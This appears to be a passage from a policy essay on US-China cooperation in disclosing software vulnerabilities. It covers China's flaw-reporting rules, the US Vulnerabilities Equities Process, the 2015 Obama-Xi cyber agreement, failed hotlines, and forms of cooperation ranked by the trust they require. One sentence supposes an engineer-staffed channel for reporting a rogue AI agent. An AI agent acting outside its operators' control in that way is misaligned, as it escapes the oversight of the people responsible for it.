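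The ministry has enforced the requirement to report flaws to it. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used software component, and followed normal disclosure practice by telling the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. The ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

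There is some evidence that Chinese agencies use what they learn this way. The security company Recorded Future found in 2017 that China's national vulnerability database, normally quicker than the American one, was slow to publish some flaws that Chinese state hackers were using. It later found that the database's operators had changed the publication dates. Researchers writing for the Atlantic Council reported in 2023 that the ministry's system shares reports with bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security. The agencies therefore have the opportunity to exploit reported flaws, but outsiders can rarely trace a particular attack to a particular report.

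The United States also keeps some software flaws secret. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in the 2023 fiscal year, but it did not say how many it kept. Agencies can also leave some flaws out of the process if they bought or received them under confidentiality agreements. WannaCry, which used a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept for its own use, also hit computers in China.

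American companies, unlike Chinese ones, have no general duty to tell their government about a flaw before they fix it. This difference is important, but it is getting smaller. Under the voluntary arrangements of June 2026, the US government may get up to 30 days with a new model before defenders do, and a federal clearinghouse collects flaws that AI finds. A Chinese router maker therefore cannot know whether the NSA saw a flaw in its product first.

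Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms is a smaller obstacle to repair than it looks, because Anthropic can still tell a banned firm about a flaw. American export rules on hacking tools also exempt technical information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability. However, the ban leaves those firms without the model, so the security gap that Mosk found between them and the Glasswing firms may keep growing.

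AI may make the remaining secrecy less valuable. If each side has a model that can find the same flaw for a few thousand dollars, the other side is more likely to find a flaw that one side keeps secret, so disclosing it gives up less. Intelligence agencies could reply that the flaws most worth keeping secret are the ones that models do not find. That may be true today, but the argument was stronger a year ago, when models found fewer flaws.

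### What earlier agreements achieved

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and set up a hotline. The security company FireEye counted more than 60 break-ins a month by China-based groups in early 2013 and fewer than five by May 2016.

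FireEye saw the decline in hacking begin in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement may not have caused it. American indictments, the threat of sanctions and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military may all have contributed. Hacking for commercial secrets later picked up again, and in 2018 a senior NSA official said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The agreement is good evidence that a narrow promise can coincide with better behaviour for a year or two, especially if private companies can count the violations, but poor evidence that the promise lasts once relations worsen.

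Technical contacts have been less ambitious. In 2011, Chinese specialists, including staff of the national response team CNCERT, worked with an American institute on joint advice for reducing spam. The Chinese and American response teams both belong to FIRST, a worldwide association of such teams, so they can reach each other without a summit. These contacts also depend on politics. In 2019, American export restrictions led FIRST to suspend Huawei, which removed one of the world's largest makers of network equipment from a forum for handling security flaws.

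Hotlines between the United States and China have failed during crises. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A channel staffed by engineers might do better, because they could report a rogue AI agent without first deciding who was to blame.

### The cooperation that asks least trust

Forms of cooperation differ in how much each side must believe about the other, and in whether outsiders could detect cheating.

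| Form of cooperation | What each side has to trust | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Urging operators to install the same published fixes | Almost nothing | Versions running on internet-connected machines |
| Finders reporting flaws directly to makers in either country | That the maker will fix the flaw and limit leaks | Dates of fixes and credits in public advisories |
| Incident alerts | That an alert is honest and complete | Very little |
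| Governments exchanging unpublished flaws | That the other will not use them | Almost nothing |
| Common release dates | That the other will not use the delay to attack | Public releases, but not secret use |

The least demanding form of coordination would be promoting fixes that are already public. When a fix for a serious open-source flaw comes out, CISA and CNCERT could tell operators in both countries to install it the same day, without revealing any secrets. This would be useful because attackers now build exploits from published fixes within hours or days. It would not help with flaws that nobody has fixed.

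Direct reporting would require slightly more trust and achieve more. American laboratories could publicly promise to treat Chinese makers like any others in their disclosure policies, and Chinese laboratories could do the same for American makers. Neither government would have to sign anything, though Beijing would have to avoid punishing companies as it punished Alibaba Cloud. Beijing could go further by exempting open-source flaws from the two-day rule until a fix was ready, and Washington could promise not to keep secret any flaw it received through the clearinghouse. Neither step seems likely soon, and outsiders could not easily check Washington's promise.

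Researchers could judge the shared patching by scanning internet-connected machines to see whether a fix reaches half of them sooner than before. For direct reporting, they could compare how quickly makers fix flaws reported from the other country with how quickly they fix flaws reported from their own. Much slower fixes for foreign reports would suggest that the reports were getting stuck or that makers distrusted them.

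Leaks would be harder to detect. Suppose attackers normally exploit 1% of such flaws before a fix comes out, and a pilot handles 300 flaws. Without leaks, there would be about three early attacks. If leaks doubled the rate, there would be about six, but chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time. Nine or more would be hard to explain by chance. A small pilot could therefore reveal a large increase in early attacks but not a small one, and a careful spy agency would keep the increase small by using few of the flaws it learned about.
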